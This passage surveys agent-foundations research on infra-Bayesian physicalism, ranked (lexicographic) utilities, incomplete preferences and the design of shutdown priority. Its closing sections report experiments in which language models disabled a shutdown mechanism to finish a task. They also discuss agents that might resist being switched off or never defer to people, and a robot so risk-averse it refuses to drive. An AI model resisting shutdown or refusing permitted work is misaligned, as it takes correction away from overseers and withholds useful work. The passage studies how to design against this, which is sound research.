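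Demski later wrote that the essay had combined three claims: that beliefs can be about events, that utilities can be too, and that uncomputable utility functions seem less strange from this point of view. One can accept the first two and still agree with Kosoy that the function on histories should be computable.

### Utility on computations

Kosoy agrees with Demski that an agent's values should not depend on its current theory of physics. If a utility function takes particle positions as input, the agent needs a new function when it learns that the world consists of quantum fields. Kosoy keeps utility functions but changes their input. In late 2021, according to episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy and Alexander Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which utility depends on which computations the universe runs and on their results.

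*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains what it means for the universe to run a computation. If two programs, A and B, each return 0 or 1, the possible lists of results are 00, 01, 10 and 11. A physical history is consistent with some of these lists. If it is consistent with only 10 and 11, something in the universe depends on A returning 1, but nothing depends on what B returns, so the universe has run A but not B. The utility function takes as input the set of consistent lists and the list that is actually correct.

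An agent that values diamonds could have a utility function about simulations of the physics that defines diamonds. It could keep this function when it adopts a new theory of matter, and could value diamonds it never observes. The agent is infra-Bayesian, so it chooses the policy with the best worst case.

#### The monotonicity principle

The original version of the theory allows only utility functions that never fall when the universe runs more computations. This restriction, called the monotonicity principle, comes from the procedure that turns beliefs about physics into beliefs about computations. That procedure never rules out that the universe runs more computations than the agent's evidence suggests. Suppose an agent has utility 0 if the universe runs a certain program and 1 if it doesn't. In the worst case, the program runs whatever the agent does, so every policy is worth 0 and the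 agent has no reason to prevent it.

Kosoy illustrates the principle with an agent that cares only about its experiences of being in a red room or a green room. The numbers below are one way to fill in the example.

| Experiences that occur | Permitted utilities | Forbidden utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Red room only | 1 | −1 |
| Green room only | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 2 |

The agent may prefer green to red, but it can't prefer having no experience to seeing the red room. In general, the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, and creating another, isolated world can never make things worse. For a selfish agent, nothing is worse than death. Most people can easily imagine outcomes they consider worse than death, and Kosoy regarded this conflict with human preferences as the main objection to the theory.

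*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction with a new translation procedure, which starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few computations as the agent's beliefs allow. The worst case no longer automatically includes every computation the agent dislikes, so the utility function can penalise some of them.

Oddly, under the new procedure, narrowing the agent's beliefs can introduce a possibility that the broader beliefs excluded. Suppose there is a single computation, which returns either 1 or 2, and only one possible state of the physical world. If the agent has no idea what the result is, the procedure implies that the universe never runs the computation. If the agent's beliefs narrow to "the result is 1", it implies that the universe does run it. The original procedure doesn't have this problem.

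A larger gap is the lack of a learning theory. Nobody has proved how quickly a physicalist agent learns to act well, or even settled on how to measure its mistakes. The definitions also use finite sets of computations and physical states, though according to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* they should extend to infinite ones. Every utility function on a finite set is bounded and continuous, so although the theory offers an answer to Demski's problem about physics, it doesn't address the endless futures in the button example.

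### Ranked values

A lexicographic utility is a list of utility functions in order of priority. The agent compares two options by the first function and uses the second function only if the options tie on the first. When outcomes are uncertain, it compares the expected value of each function in the same order.

Suppose the first function is 1 if an agent obeys an instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and the second measures how well it does its task. Three possible outcomes are A = (1, 1), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 1), and the agent ranks them in that order. Any gamble between A and C with a positive chance p of C has a first component of 1 − p, so it is worse than B, no matter how small p is. If a single real-valued utility function u represented these preferences, it would have to satisfy

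u(B) > (1 − p) u(A) + p u(C)

for every positive p. As p shrinks, the right side approaches u(A), so u(B) would have to be at least u(A). But A is better than B, so no such function exists. These preferences violate the continuity axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, since no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Real numbers have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough copies of any positive amount add up to more than any other amount. A lexicographic utility that ranks obedience above success at a task is non-Archimedean, because no amount of success makes up for disobedience. Samuel Alexander calls the limits that real-valued rewards place on reinforcement learning the "Archimedean trap". He argues that a generally intelligent agent should be able to handle tasks with non-Archimedean rewards, so traditional reinforcement learning, which uses real numbers, will probably not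 produce one.

Real-number rewards cannot represent an endless series of prizes, each better than the last by at least 1, and a gold medal better than all of them. The rewards for the prizes eventually exceed every real number, so none is large enough for the medal. A designer could instead give prize n a reward of 1 − 1/n and the medal a reward of 1. This preserves the order, but shrinks the step from prize 10 to prize 11 to about 0.009. The agent would still choose correctly between prizes it was sure to get, but it would take the wrong risks. How much this matters depends on whether agents face such tasks.

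#### Applying the tests to ranked values

Lexicographic utilities pass two of the three tests of admissibility if every function on the list is bounded and continuous, the beliefs are ordinary probabilities, and there are finitely many actions and percepts. All the expected values then exist, and there is a best policy. The limit of any convergent sequence of policies that are best for the first function is also best for it, so the second function has a maximum among those policies, and the same argument works for the rest of the list.

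Comparing options is difficult because the agent may use the second function only if two options tie exactly on the first, and an algorithm can't in general confirm a tie. So if the expected values are computable, the agent's choice is only limit computable.

Exact ties may also be too rare for the lower priorities to matter. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the example of a robot whose highest priority is not to kill anyone. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so the robot might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee. An agent with AIXI's beliefs would probably find a tiny difference in risk between almost any two actions, so its first priority would decide almost every choice. Ignoring every risk below one in a million would allow the robot to drive, but a million trips,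 each with a risk just below that limit, would have about a 63% chance of killing someone.

### Incomplete preferences

A person may also have several values without any ranking between them. Suppose option x scores 3 for speed and 1 for comfort, and option y scores 1 for speed and 3 for comfort. Somebody who cares about both speed and comfort may be unable to say which option is better. Their preferences are then incomplete, and a set of utility functions represents them better than a single one. The person prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good by every function and better by at least one.

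People who compare answers for a reward model usually have to pick a winner anyway. Benavoli and colleagues model this by assuming people weigh their values slightly differently each time. In the example, suppose the weight on speed averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The person picks x when the weight is above 0.5, which happens about 84% of the time, and picks y otherwise. If x were better on both counts, they would pick it every time.

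A learner that assumes a single utility function treats these reversals as mistakes. This affects whether a robot accepts supervision. In the model of Benavoli and colleagues, a robot learns a person's utility function from choices and can then act, do nothing or defer to the person. If the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain about their utility function, deferring is never the robot's best option. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that used only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while robots that accounted for their uncertainty sometimes did.

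Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to answer that two options are incomparable. In one demonstration, they recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 choices among 60 options, up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same. The agent's preferences are then incomplete too. If each function is bounded and continuous, there is still a policy that no other policy beats on every function under the conditions above, because any policy that maximises an average of the functions with positive weights has this property. But there are usually many such policies, and the preferences don't determine which one to choose. In the model, the robot takes no action when its options are incomparable, and Benavoli and colleagues expect it to defer to the person more often.

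### Priority for a shutdown instruction

Benavoli and colleagues apply ranked values to designing an agent that shuts down when told to, doesn't otherwise cause its own shutdown, and is still useful. They cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

If preferences about shutting down don't depend on the task, and vice versa, then under standard conditions the utility is the sum of one number for shutting down or staying on and another for the task. The first number has to depend on the instruction. The agent should receive a bonus for shutting down if the person has told it to, and for staying on otherwise.

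The bonus for obeying must be larger than anything the agent could gain by disobeying. If a task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 is enough. But if the agent has three tasks, disobeying might gain it 30, and with enough tasks any finite bonus becomes too small. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because ∞ + 2 equals ∞ + 9, so the agent could no longer distinguish a task done well from one done badly. A lexicographic utility avoids both problems because it ranks outcomes first by compliance and then by the total value of all tasks.

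This argument for ranked values depends on the total having no upper limit. If later rewards are discounted and the total can't exceed 10, a bonus of 11 for obeying is enough to guarantee obedience when outcomes are certain. When they are uncertain, an agent with this bonus would accept a 10% risk of disobeying, an expected loss of 1.1, in return for a gain of 2 on its task. An agent with ranked values would refuse, but it would also give up its entire task to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of disobeying. Benavoli and colleagues think strict priority is more workable for shutdown than for a rule like "do not kill", because the instruction is clear and designers can prepare for its consequences, as when a human pilot takes over from an autopilot.

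An agent may not learn such priorities from comparisons. If the data don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, a model will learn whichever preference is more common. Suppose the person wanted a shutdown in 60 of 100 comparisons. The model then learns that shutting down is better in general, and the agent may switch itself off when the person wants it to work. If the majority were reversed, the agent might resist being switched off. Even if the data include the request, there may be too few examples for the model to learn that the request applies regardless of the task, so the agent might comply during some tasks and not others.

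More comparisons between definite outcomes can't establish strict priority, because any finite set of them that fits a ranked list also fits a single utility function with a large enough finite bonus. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building the priority into the agent by hand and learning only the utility of the tasks from preferences. They leave open how to do this in practice.
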